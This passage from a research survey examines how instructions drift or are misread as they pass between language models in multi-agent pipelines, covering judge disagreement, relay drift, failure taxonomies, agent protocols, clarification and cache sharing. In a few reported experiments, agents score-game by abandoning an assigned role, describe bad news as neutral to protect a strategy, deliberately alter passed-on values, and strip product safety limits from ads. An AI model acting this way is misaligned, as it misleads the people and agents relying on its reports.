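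GPT-5.4 Nano's remaining disagreements look more like a lack of ability. When it and Opus disagreed about whether a conversation was harmful at all, Nano was the one that flagged it 93% of the time, often because it reacted to a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusions. The three strongest models still had 191 disagreements across the three categories tested. In most of those that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, the models cited different but real clauses of the document. The documents also set a level of caution, such as "HIGH" or "MODERATE", and the models applied these levels differently, as they do with vague words elsewhere.

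### When agreement is the wrong goal

Some disagreement over rules is legitimate. Lawmakers may leave a standard open so that it can adapt to cases they didn't foresee, as He and colleagues point out. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes an insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". A human judge would normally compare the competing definitions and justify a choice between them. A model may state one reading as fact, without showing that there was a choice to make. If every model in a pipeline gives the same reading, there will be no disagreement to reveal the ambiguity.

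Han and Kim tested whether making judges agree also makes them right. In three rubrics, they found the clauses on which five judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human ratings. For news summaries, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely changed it (0.572), so the clauses with the most disagreement were ones the judges read differently.

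The judges came no closer to the human experts, however. The correlation between their scores and the experts' changed by −0.007, with a confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. On the other two rubrics, for medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, agreement did not clearly improve, either among the judges or with people. On all three rubrics, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the others, though these differences could be due to chance. Three of the five judges were Claude models, as was the model that did the rewriting, which may have made agreement easier.

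Other studies also find that models agree with each other more than with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. The size of the gap depends on the rubric. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other on a rubric with checkable criteria, but only 58% and 66% as much on two subjective rubrics.

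*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how models and human examiners judged essays for the Thai bar exam. On answers that divided the three examiners, 22 of 26 models sided with the same two. Those 22 models came from many companies and ranged from small to very large. The majority may have been right, but a pipeline that mixed these models would rarely produce the third examiner's reading.

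Consistency is still valuable when the choice matters little, such as whether a "short" reply means two sentences or three. When the choice matters, Han and Kim suggest using disagreement between models to find ambiguous clauses, then settling them with human labels or the rule's original instructions. In the shop, the dispute over the refund email shows that the rule doesn't cover omissions. A model could end the dispute by adding "false" before "misleading", and every later email could then leave out the fee without objection, but the shop should decide whether customers learn about the fee.

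## What happens to an instruction as it passes through several models?

In the refund dispute, both of the shop's models received the rule they interpreted differently. In a longer pipeline, a model often receives only what the previous model wrote, which may leave out part of the instruction. This relay drift can occur even when all the models in the chain are identical. Most experiments on it track advertisements, news stories or translations, and few track instructions.

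### How a limit disappears

Suppose the shop's owner writes: "Update the payment client to 6.2, but only if no more than 1% of test payments fail. It probably works with the refund page, though nobody has checked." Three models handle the request before it reaches a fourth, which releases the update to customers. All the messages are invented.

| Step | Message to the next model | What is missing |
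|---|---|---|
| The coordinator selects what the planner needs | "Update the payment client to 6.2 if no more than 1% of test payments fail." | The doubt about the refund page |
| The planner compresses it | "Run the payment tests. If they pass, we update to 6.2." | The 1% limit |
| The tester rewords it for the release model | "Payment tests passed. 6.2 is ready for customers." | The number of failures |

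Suppose 4 of 200 test payments fail, or 2%, and the tester's software counts any failure rate below 5% as a pass. The tester's report is accurate by that standard, but the owner's limit would have stopped the update.

Each edit is reasonable on its own. The refund page isn't part of the planner's job, "pass" normally implies some threshold, and a release model mainly needs a verdict. But the release model can't recover what was lost, because it has neither the owner's message nor the test figures. If it had both, it could compare 2% with 1% and stop the release.

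The planner and the tester also interpreted "pass" differently. The planner used it to mean the owner's 1%, but the shortened instruction left out that figure, so the tester applied its software's default of 5%.

### From a technical report to an advertisement

Huang and colleagues tested a real chain of this kind. An agent in the role of research engineer read a technical report on a product and wrote an interpretation. An advertising designer, who never saw the report, turned the interpretation into an advertisement. A product manager, who saw only the designer's draft, polished it.

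They define drift by comparing the meaning of the original message m₀ with the meaning that the last agent takes from the final message m_K, after K handoffs:

D(φ(m₀), φ̂(m_K)) > 0

Here φ gives the intended meaning, φ̂ gives the agent's interpretation, and D is any suitable measure of the difference between them. Even a trivial change is drift if the definition is taken literally.

As a more practical measure, the experiment had GPT-5 compare each finished advertisement with the original report and score it from 1 (fully accurate) to 10 (invented claims). Mild exaggeration scored 2 or 3, leaving out an important limit scored 4 to 6, and a severe inaccuracy scored 7 or 8.

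Huang and colleagues ran the chain three times for each of five products. Average scores for the products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33, with an overall average of 6.4. The evaluation found 61 errors, about four per advertisement. Most were omissions (32) or exaggerations (24), while three were misrepresentations and two were fabrications.

One of the products was an invented phone, the Stellar X1. The table follows two of its limits along the chain.

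| Stage | Water | 10x digital zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | Tested in fresh water, not advised for beach or pool use | Loses quality |
| Research engineer | Not guaranteed in salty water, "such as pools or ocean water" | May lose quality |
| Advertising designer | Withstands spills and splashes, perfect for "adventure seekers" | No need to fear losing quality |
| Product manager | Withstands spills and splashes, ideal for "adventurers" | Doesn't lose quality |

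The engineer weakened the report's warnings before they reached the designer, changing "not advised" to "not guaranteed" and a definite loss of quality to a possible one. Yet Huang and colleagues say no drift occurred at the first stage.

Most of the damage still came from the designer, who had read the warning about pools and the sea but left it out. Lack of access to the report mattered more at the next step, where the manager, who didn't have the report, couldn't restore the warning.

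The designer's task was to write appealing copy, and no agent had instructions to preserve the limits. A human copywriter with the same brief might also have left out the beach. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drift came from the handoffs, because it has no human comparison and no condition in which one agent writes the advertisement directly from the report. The account of the experiment doesn't name the model behind the three agents. Only the product varied between groups, so the scores aren't evidence of whether mixing models would make a difference.

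### When an ambiguity disappears

A pipeline can also pass along an unclear instruction that the same model would question on its own. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o four ambiguous or mistaken requests, first on its own and then in pipelines where a front-end agent passed work to other agents. On its own, GPT-4o asked for clarification or pointed out the problem every time, by their count. In three runs of each request in the pipelines, the front-end agent never did either.

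In one request, a customer with 500 Apple shares asked for "a trade order for 100 shares". GPT-4o on its own asked whether to buy or sell, but the pipeline produced an order to buy. In another, a traveller wanted to see the remains of the Colossus of Apollo in Rhode Island, though the real statue stood on the Greek island of Rhodes. The planner suggested a local museum where visitors could "discover the mystery" of the statue, and the next agent returned a booking number.

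The scores of 0% and 100% overstate the contrast. Asked to invest $1,000 in "ARK Fund", GPT-4o alone listed several ARK funds and general steps for investing, without asking which fund the customer meant. The researchers' definition of clarification requires an agent to stop and identify the problem, so counting this answer as a pass was generous. The role prompts given to the agents in the pipelines may also have discouraged questions, even without a handoff. Still, the ambiguity disappeared in pipelines where the same model filled every role.

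Some changes in a handoff are deliberate. In another of these experiments, a simulated drone received the true values of locations on a map and passed them to a second drone. Both drones had instructions to put the team's score first and their own second. The first drone changed 72 of the 128 values it passed on, often swapping a 1 and a 2 so that the second drone would leave the best locations alone. A test that only counted altered values would wrongly classify these changes as drift.

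### Does it help to show every model the original?

The evidence is mixed on whether showing every agent the original request helps, as it should if losing access to that request causes the trouble. Huang and colleagues had one agent divide the work on a coffee shop market report among three others. Those three saw only their assignments in nine runs, and also saw the user's request in another nine.

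GPT-5 then scored how much work the workers duplicated, from 1 to 10. The average was 3.2 when workers saw only their assignments and 4.3 when they also saw the user's request. Most of the increase came from one moderately vague request, where the average rose from 4.3 to 7.0. The workers may have tried to answer the whole request as well as do their own part. The score doesn't measure whether they preserved the user's requirements, which they might have done better when they could see the request.

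When every agent sees an instruction, they can also keep following it after they should have dropped it. In a simulated trading pipeline, an analyst, a planner and a trader all saw a user's initial strategy, such as never selling a certain share. The system's main goal was to protect the user's money, and following the strategy came second. As the news about the investment got worse, only one of 12 runs changed course early. The strategy stayed intact, but in some runs the analyst distorted the evidence against it by describing bad news as neutral.

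### Longer chains

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) adapted the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line and compare the last version with the first. Each language model received a text, wrote a new one based on it and passed that on. The study tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts were.

Biases too small to notice in one text could build up along the chain and pull the texts towards a typical value, called an attractor. Attractors were stronger for toxicity than for length. A blunt warning could similarly soften over several rewrites, even if no single rewrite changed it much, though the experiment didn't test such instructions.

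Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) report that each of those chains used one model. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, they tested both single-model and mixed chains. Most of their experiments translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small and now old. To measure accuracy, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each version into individual claims and check them against the original text.

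One article reported that a lorry driver was fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After Llama had translated the article into Thai and back ten times, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. The number was unchanged, but it was now the amount of the fine instead of the value of the car. After 100 round trips, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation. The same error in the shop's chain could apply the 1% figure to customer complaints instead of failed payments.

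Much of the damage can happen early. In a chain that passed through French and Thai and used both models, only 6.3% of the claims were still accurate after ten rounds. Another 90 rounds lowered this to about 4%. Each round contained three translations, so ten rounds meant 30 model calls, far more than the three steps in the shop example.

How much is lost depends on the task as well as the number of steps. Both models lost facts several times faster when translating through Thai than through French. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. French also shares an alphabet and many words with English.

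Temperature made a large difference as well. When Llama translated 30 news articles into French and back at a temperature close to zero, accuracy fell slightly over the first two rounds and then levelled off. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. More explicit instructions to preserve the text also reduced the losses.

The low-temperature result suggests how mixing models could add drift. Llama had probably reached a version of each article that it could translate into French and back almost unchanged. Another model might change that version, and its edits could then cause Llama to make new changes. The researchers ran the temperature test only on Llama, so this remains a guess.

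### Does mixing models add drift?

Mohamed and colleagues also ran chains in which Llama or Mistral, picked at random, did each translation. The table compares how fast the chains lost facts from news articles, with standard errors in brackets.

| Chain | Through French | Through Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Llama only | −0.004 (0.003) | −0.018 (0.009) |
| Mistral only | −0.007 (0.004) | −0.038 (0.022) |
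| Both models | −0.007 (0.004) | −0.035 (0.019) |

The figures are average slopes of the accuracy score and are useful only for comparing chains. They can't be the average loss per round over all 100 rounds, because Llama's loss through Thai would then add up to 180% of the facts.

Mohamed and colleagues describe the mixed chain through French as slightly worse than either model alone, but in their printed figures it ties with Mistral. Through Thai, the mixed chain did a little better than Mistral and much worse than Llama.

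If mixing had no effect of its own, one might expect the mixed chain to fall halfway between the two models, at −0.0055 for French and −0.028 for Thai. Both results are worse than that, but the differences are well within the standard errors. A simpler explanation than a clash between models is that Llama can't recover a fact once Mistral has dropped it, so the weaker model can determine much of the result even if it does only half of the work.

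Adding a third model, Gemma-2-9B, to a French and Thai chain slightly slowed the loss of accuracy. After ten rounds, 7.5% of the claims were accurate, compared with 6.3% for the two-model chain. The researchers attribute this to Gemma's larger size. This small gain counts against the idea that every additional model makes a chain worse.

Rephrasing gave the clearest sign that mixing models can hurt. The models repeatedly reworded 30 news articles and were told to keep the full meaning. The text drifted from the originals faster in the chain that combined Llama and Mistral than in chains that used either model alone, and it drifted fastest in the chain with all three models. The order was the same for wording and for factual accuracy, so different writing styles don't fully explain the result.

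Rephrasing is also closer than translation to what a coordinating model does with an instruction. But 30 articles is a small sample, and few pipelines reword a message 100 times. Gemma helped in one task and seemed to hurt in the other, which suggests the effect depends on each model's strengths.

A better test would keep the roles and prompts fixed and try every assignment of models to roles. Take a chain with one sender and one receiver, and let L_AB be the share of an instruction's requirements that disappear when model A sends and model B receives. The extra loss from mixing is

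E = ½(L_AB + L_BA) − ½(L_AA + L_BB)

Each half of the formula includes each model once as sender and once as receiver. If the sender's and receiver's losses add together, differences in skill cancel and E contains only the effect of the pairing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A loses 10% of the requirements when it plays both roles and model B loses 30%, an average of 20%. If the two mixed pairs lose 18% and 22%, they also average 20%, so E is zero even though both do worse than A alone. If they lose 26% and 30%, they average 28%, so mixing has added 8 percentage points to the loss. A builder who compared the mixed pairs only with A would blame mixing in both cases.

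The test should use instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a limit, a deadline or an exception. It should count how many requirements remain after each handoff and record what the last model does. Repeated runs would show how much the results vary by chance.

Mohamed and colleagues come close to this design, but their chains carry news articles, and no model has to act on them at the end. The MapCoder experiments described earlier swapped one model at a time, but they counted solved problems rather than lost requirements.

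These experiments make it plausible that mixing models adds some drift when they reword text freely. They give better evidence that the task, the temperature and the weakest model in the chain affect drift.

A mixed pipeline can also behave differently even when the whole message gets through. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which one agent fetched items and another packed them, and they penalized the packer for being idle. As the packer, GPT-4o mini waited for its items in all ten runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the fetching in nine of its ten runs, four of them from the start.

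Given the same role and the same penalty, GPT-4o mini kept to the role even as its score fell, while Gemini prioritized its score. If a builder replaced one with the other as the packer, the agent fetching items might find a shelf empty, even though its own instructions hadn't changed.

### How often do agents misunderstand each other?

The experiments so far use tasks that researchers designed to expose a problem. The best-known count of failures in more ordinary multi-agent systems is MAST, a list of 14 failure types from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025).

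According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), human experts identified the 14 types by examining runs of five open-source systems on 150 tasks. The collection has since grown to 1,642 records of runs from seven systems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that a language model labelled these records, so the counts depend partly on how that model interprets the categories.

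MAST divides the failures into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. *ToMAS* (2026) describes the misalignment failures as failures to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. It concludes from MAST that most failures come from problems with specification and coordination, not from weak models.

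The group names don't reliably show how often agents misunderstand each other. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) gives percentages for 13 of the 14 types. The table groups the types by how they relate to meaning.

| Failure | Share | Could it involve a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing despite an ambiguity | 6.8% | Yes |
| Disobeying the task description | 11.8% | Possibly |
| Straying from the task | 7.4% | Possibly |
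| Acting outside the assigned role | 1.5% | Possibly |
| Losing the conversation history, withholding information or ignoring another agent | 5.5% | Usually no, but the next agent may lack information |
| Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning | 13.2% | No |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | No |
| Restarting the conversation or stopping too early | 8.4% | No |
| Missing or incorrect checks | 17.3% | Usually no |

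The percentages add up to 87.6%. If they are shares of all failures, the missing type accounts for the other 12.4%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents them as rates in its own runs, but they may come from the original MAST collection.

MAST's misalignment group accounts for 32.3% of the failures. In about two fifths of those, an agent acted against its own reasoning, which can happen without misunderstanding anyone else. Only 6.8% of all failures clearly involve an unclear instruction. Adding the three rows marked "possibly" raises the total to 27.5%, but that may include agents that disobeyed a task description they had read correctly.

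Researchers can also interpret the categories differently. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* lists type 2.4 as withholding information, while *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as agents settling on different interpretations of a target. Two teams could therefore count different events under the same label.

A newer list, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer and allows several labels for each. This suits a study of how errors spread. But agents may misunderstand each other just as often in discussions that reach a correct answer, so the list can't show how much misunderstanding raises the risk of a wrong one.

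Neither list has a category for failures between different models. To find out whether mixed systems fail more often, researchers would have to record which model each agent used and compare otherwise similar systems.

### Can one model catch another's mistake?

Later models in a chain can correct earlier models' errors or add new ones. In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, five agents took turns working on a medical case. The second agent recommended the treatment that followed clinical guidelines, but the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended the wrong one.

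The last two agents audited the plan and wrote the final decision. With no information about the third agent's status, they chose the right treatment in all ten runs. When their prompts described the third agent as highly experienced, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though the prompts also included a reminder that authorities can be wrong. A coordinating model could likewise keep the next model from checking a message by introducing it as coming from "the expert planner".

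A mistake can remain after the last handoff even if several agents noticed it. Huang and colleagues also had ten agents judge a false news story about a battery. Seven favoured popular sources, and three looked for expert evidence, which included the inventors' retraction. The agent that summarised their views called the story true in six of ten runs.

In four of the six runs, more agents judged the story "fake" than "true", but the final summary did not reflect that conclusion. The figures for those runs don't support the researchers' suggestion that the summary followed a mistaken majority.

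*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes two related failures. Criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view, and, in a separate case, the later stages of a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had found substantial evidence.

These experiments gave agents different roles or information but didn't test whether a different model makes a better checker. In the MapCoder experiments, using o3 as the debugger slightly improved a pipeline that otherwise used GPT-4o. But using o3 in all four roles worked even better, so the gain may have come from o3's greater ability rather than from its being a different model.

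A fair comparison should also give each system the same budget. *ToMAS* cites studies in which simpler systems generally did better on equal budgets. For example, drawing several answers from one system and picking the best often matched or beat a team of agents.

A second model helps most when its mistakes differ from the first model's. Suppose two models each misread 10% of instructions. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same instruction only 1% of the time. If half of each model's misreadings come from gaps they share, both misread the same instruction at least 5% of the time.

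Models from different companies seem to share many readings, as with the old library versions they chose and their verdicts on the Thai bar exam. This is probably in part because they learn from much of the same text. Using a checker from another company therefore doesn't guarantee an independent reading.

Differences between the models can cause a mismatch or reveal one, depending on what the second model receives. In the shop, a release model from another company might consider a 2% failure rate too high to proceed, but it can object only if the tester's message includes that figure.

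## What makes instructions between models harder to misread?

The shop could require the tester to fill in a field for the number of failed payments in every test report, so that software can send back any report that leaves it blank. A fixed format changes the message itself, unlike adapting prompts to the receiver, retesting them when a model changes, sharing a list of names or rewriting unclear rules. A builder can also have the receiver ask questions or restate the task, or the builder can attach the original instruction to every message or pass on a model's internal data instead of text.

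### Why a shared format didn't secure a shared meaning

Researchers were standardising messages between programs long before language models. KQML, from the early 1990s, gave each message a standard envelope and a label for its purpose, such as asking or telling. The content was usually written in a separate formal language. KQML did not formally define these labels, and *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) gives this as one reason for its limited use in large systems.

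FIPA ACL, a standard from 2000, defined the labels through the programs' beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a program should send an "inform" message only if it believes the content. *G2CP* (2026) recounts Singh's objection that meaning should rest on commitments everyone can observe, not on private mental states. In the shop, anyone can check whether the tester sent the failure count it had promised, but not what it believes.

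FIPA messages also relied on ontologies, like the ones Chethan wrote for factories. Each message had a field for naming its ontology, but *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) describes this field as a mere label. It gave programs no way to reconcile different definitions. Suppose the planner and coder both name the ontology "shop-software", but "client" means the payment library in the planner's copy and the customers' app in the coder's. If the planner asks the coder to update the client, the request is valid in both copies, but the coder updates the app instead of the library.

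### What current protocols leave to the model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects models to tools. Each tool has a plain-language description and a schema, a machine-readable list of its inputs and their types. Software can use the schema to reject a call that omits a required input or puts text where a number belongs, but it can't check whether the model understood the description. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool called book_flight, whose schema doesn't establish what a booking involves or how to handle unusual cases.

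The Agentic AI Foundation says the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), originally from Google, standardises the tasks agents work on, the messages they exchange, the results they produce and a card that describes each agent. The card must include a name and a description, but Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines both as text for people to read. A message can also consist entirely of ordinary text, so "update the client to the current version" is a valid A2A message.

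A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the protocol doesn't reveal which model it runs on. To adapt its wording to the receiver, a sender would have to get this information elsewhere. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes the overall change since FIPA ACL as a trade-off in which the newer protocols are easier to use on the web but rely on a language model to interpret descriptions that FIPA ACL would have expressed in formal logic.

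A2A lets a receiver pause a task and request more input, but the receiving model still has to detect that it needs more. When Yuan and colleagues compared 18 protocols, A2A was one of the few with explicit support for clarification. They found little or no support in MCP for clarification, shared context or checking that an action matches the request. Their scores are judgements based mainly on the published specifications, not test results.

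Strict fields can also be ambiguous. Suppose the planner's instruction has a field called "max_failure_rate", and the planner enters 1 to mean 1%. A tester that reads the number as a proportion would accept the release even if every payment failed. The format check wouldn't catch the mistake, because 1 is valid under both readings. Calling the field "max_failed_payments_percent" would prevent this, but someone has to foresee the problem.

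### What structure can cost

Prajapati and Mohite (2026) found in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* that a fixed format can badly hurt a small model's performance. They had Qwen2.5-7B, running on an ordinary computer, play five roles in turn: restating the problem, planning, solving, checking and giving a final verdict. Each role had to write JSON, a common format made of named fields, in one version and plain text in the other. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the number of problems in brackets.

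| Test | One direct call | Five roles, JSON | Five roles, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.0% (500) | 45.0% (200) | 82.0% (500) |
| HumanEval (Python) | 96.3% (164) | 56.0% (50) | 81.7% (164) |

The smaller JSON sample probably doesn't explain the maths result. The plain-text version made 90 mistakes on 500 problems. If the 200 problems in the JSON sample were among those 500, the plain-text version solved at least 110 of them (55%), even if all 90 mistakes were in that group. The coding result is less secure, because in the same worst case the plain-text version would have solved only 20 of the 50 problems.

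Prajapati and Mohite write that only the communication format changed, but they also rewrote the prompts for each role and removed the step that parsed the output. When parsing failed in the JSON version, the next role received the broken text. They put the rate of malformed JSON at 30% to 40% but don't show the count. If failures were independent, at least one of the four messages passed between roles would be broken in 76% to 87% of runs.

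The experiment shows that a format can introduce errors when a model can't follow it reliably. It doesn't show two models reading a message differently, because one model played every role. Larger models are better at producing JSON, and some providers can force a model's output to fit a given structure. Forcing the structure prevents malformed messages, but it can't ensure that the values are right.

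### Asking before acting

Clarifying questions can deal with problems that a format's designers didn't foresee. *AgentAsk* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) places a small extra model at each handoff between agents. This model sees the user's request, the message and the recent exchange, then decides whether to ask a question and which agent should answer it. It was first trained to imitate a stronger model's questions, then rewarded for questions that needed no follow-up and penalized for asking too often.

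In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent calculated the quarter from the whole book and was about to pass on "50 pages left". The extra model asked whether "one quarter" referred to the remainder, and the agent corrected its answer to 60.

Lin and colleagues tested this in four multi-agent systems, with GPT-4o mini doing the main work in each. Average scores across five tests of maths, coding and general knowledge rose by 3.29 to 3.45 points when the small model asked the questions, and by 4.40 to 4.69 points when GPT-5 asked them. The abstract's headline figure of 4.69 therefore comes from the runs with GPT-5.

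In the detailed results for three of the systems, the small model added 3.3% to 9.7% to the cost and 3% to 19% to the running time, although the abstract puts both below 10%. GPT-5 added about 18% to 44% to the cost. A repeat with a different temperature and random seed gave the small model slightly lower average gains of 2.56 to 3.34 points. One table gives a model trained by another method exactly the same 20 scores as the systems with no questions, which suggests an error in the paper.

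One question was enough in 82.5% of cases where a message lacked a detail, but in 58.3% of cases where a name or symbol had come to refer to different things. The second kind of fault is closer to an interpretation mismatch. A problem counted as resolved if no further question followed, which doesn't prove that the agents agreed.

Part of the gain may come from the extra model checking the message against the user's request, which it sees at every step. The study doesn't isolate this effect, because it has no condition in which that model checks the message without asking anything. Asking a question also requires someone who knows the answer. In another example, an agent had to add up cups of water and flour and teaspoons of salt. When asked whether to convert the teaspoons into cups, it changed its mind and got the expected answer without learning anything new about what the user wanted.

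A receiver may also fail to notice that a word is ambiguous. Fleming and colleagues at Cisco compared three ways for a model to handle unclear requests. The model could guess, ask a question whenever it chose to, or use a schema to label each part of the request as clear, ambiguous or missing and ask about anything unresolved. They propose that two agents first agree on a numbered version of the schema. If a request then mentioned "New York", the receiver would ask which airport the sender meant.

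The table shows how often each approach gave the right answer on ambiguous requests. The flight requests left open which of eight airlines to use.

| Ambiguous requests | Model | Guess | Ask freely | Ask using the schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (1,172) | Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
| General questions (1,172) | Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight requests (57) | Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
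| Flight requests (57) | Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

When Claude Sonnet was free to ask for clarification on the general questions, it averaged 1.10 model calls per question. Each clarification needs at least one more call, so it asked about at most roughly one question in ten, although all of them were ambiguous. The schema version made two calls for each ambiguous question and one for each clear question. On ambiguous flight requests, the schema version made only one call, compared with about three when the model was free to ask.

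Fleming and colleagues then removed the list of possible meanings and kept everything else the same. On a sample of 300 general questions, Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the ambiguous ones fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% it got by guessing. On flight requests, accuracy stayed at 72%. A model can detect without a list that a request doesn't name an airline, but it may need one to detect that a familiar phrase has several meanings. Similarly, the shop's coder could detect a missing version number without a list but still need a list of the shop's programs to detect that "client" is ambiguous.

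These results are probably better than a real pipeline would achieve, because a program that always had the right answer replied to the questions. Fleming and colleagues also ran each test only once.

### Read-back and test cases

In read-back, the receiving model restates the task, and the sender checks the restatement before any work starts. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. The check can catch a misreading even when the receiver hasn't noticed a problem. In a pipeline, read-back adds about two model calls to each handoff, one to restate the task and one to check it.

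Read-back catches details that the receiver has dropped or changed, and it works best when the receiver replaces general words with specific ones. If the coder replies "I'll install version 5.4 of the payment library", the planner can correct a wrong version before anything changes. The planner couldn't spot that mistake if the coder replied "I'll update the client to the current version".

The same thing could happen in the shop's chain, where "pass" means at most 1% failures to the planner and below 5% to the tester. If the tester replied "I'll run the payment tests, and we'll update if they pass," the planner would read "pass" in its own sense and approve.

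To put this more generally, let m be what sender A means, f_A(m) the words it chooses, and g_B the meaning that receiver B gives to words. B understands m′ = g_B(f_A(m)) and restates it as f_B(m′). A approves if its own reading of the restatement matches what it meant:

g_A(f_B(m′)) = m

This can be true even when m′ differs from m. If B turns "pass" into the wrong limit and then turns that limit back into "pass", A reads the word as it originally intended and doesn't detect B's error.

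To check how the tester has read an instruction, the planner could give it an invented result and ask whether the update should go ahead, instead of asking it to restate the instruction.

| Failed payments out of 200 | Planner's answer | Tester's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Update | Update |
| 4 | Don't update | Update |
| 20 | Don't update | Don't update |

Only the middle case exposes the mismatch, because the two models disagree when 3 to 9 of the 200 payments fail but agree on an obvious success or failure. The planner doesn't know the tester's limit, but it can choose the cases on either side of its own limit, which are 2 and 3 failures. A tester with a looser limit would approve 3 failures, and one with a stricter limit would reject 2, so these two cases would expose any difference in limits that could change the decision.

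The tester must answer before it sees the planner's answers, or it could copy them. Words without a numerical limit need more test cases. For the rule against misleading emails, a case in which an email leaves out a fee would show that the shop's two models read the rule differently, but only if someone thought to include that case. A model could also answer the case correctly and still act differently during the real job.

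### Passing on the original

A sender can check the receiver's reading only against the information the sender has. If an earlier model has already dropped the 1% limit, the next two models' readings can match and still be wrong. Attaching the owner's original message to every later message keeps the limit visible to each model.

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much a message can leave out. One Qwen3 model read a maths problem and wrote a message to a Qwen3 model of another size, which had to give the answer. Across six pairings, receivers that saw only the message solved 18.57% to 56.79% of GSM8K problems. In the pairing where an 8-billion-parameter model wrote to a 4-billion-parameter one, the receiver solved 89.39% when it could also see the problem.

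This gap overstates how much the original helps in most pipelines. A receiver that sees a maths question can solve it without the message, but a release model can't work out how many payments failed by rereading the owner's request.

Attaching the original doesn't settle what its words mean. If the owner had written "only if the tests pass", the models could all read that sentence and still apply different limits. Attaching the original also gives every model more text to read, and it can lead agents to do each other's work, as seems to have happened in the coffee shop experiment by Huang and colleagues.

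The original can also become outdated. If the planner learns that version 6.3 fixes a fault in 6.2, the owner's message and the newest instruction will name different versions. The pipeline then needs a rule for which text applies, for example that the owner's limits always hold while the newest message determines the next step.

### Handing over internal states instead of text

A more radical proposal is to stop using text between models. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* argues that a model loses information whenever it turns its internal state into words. A function f maps the space of internal states, H, to the space of texts, L:

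f: H → L

Many different states can produce the same text, so the receiver can't be sure which one the sender was in. According to the paper, the resulting errors add up over repeated exchanges, and better prompts can't remove them entirely. The paper therefore recommends that agents exchange structured numerical messages and that developers train models to do so.

The argument is theoretical, with no experiments, and it doesn't show that the lost information matters. Losing a distinction causes trouble only when that distinction would have changed what the receiver does. If two internal states both call for installing version 6.2, for example, it doesn't matter that they produce the same sentence.

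Most of the recent experiments pass a KV cache from one model to another. The cache holds numbers that a model stores for each token as it reads, then uses when it writes. Two copies of the same model can share a cache directly, so the second can continue as if it had read the text. *KVMARK* (2026) cites results in which sharing a cache, without further training, led to higher accuracy on maths, common-sense and coding tests than sending text.

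Different models can't directly exchange caches. They may split text into different tokens and have different numbers of layers, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) notes that their layers don't correspond one to one. Even models with the same architecture learn different internal representations when trained separately.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by training an adapter, a small network that converts one model's cache for use by another. They first trained it to reproduce the cache the receiver would have built from the same text, then tuned it to help the receiver answer questions. Receivers given the converted cache but not the question solved 81.58% to 91.43% of GSM8K problems. The 4-billion-parameter receiver reached 91.36% with about a fifth of the computation used when it received text and the question instead.

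However, the adapters had trained on questions of the same kind, and text did better than the cache on some tests outside that training. When both models could see the question, text scored higher on one general-knowledge test for all six pairings and on a medical test for five of them. In a transfer from Mistral to Qwen without the question, the cache scored higher than text on all three kinds of task used in training and lower on all three others.

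The same caution applies to an experiment in which two agents, both running an 8-billion-parameter model, each held a document, and a third, running a 4-billion-parameter model, answered a question about both documents. The third agent gave exactly the right answer 56% of the time when it received converted caches, compared with 24% when it received the full documents as text. Chen and colleagues had trained the adapter on this task, which could also have taught the receiving model to answer in the expected form.

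Each direction between two models needs its own adapter, so ten different models that all exchange caches would need 90 adapters. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) avoids the training for certain pairs whose attention mechanisms, the parts that read the cache, have the same layout, and reports that the receiver can start its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. This makes caches more practical for related models, but not for an arbitrary mix of models from different companies.

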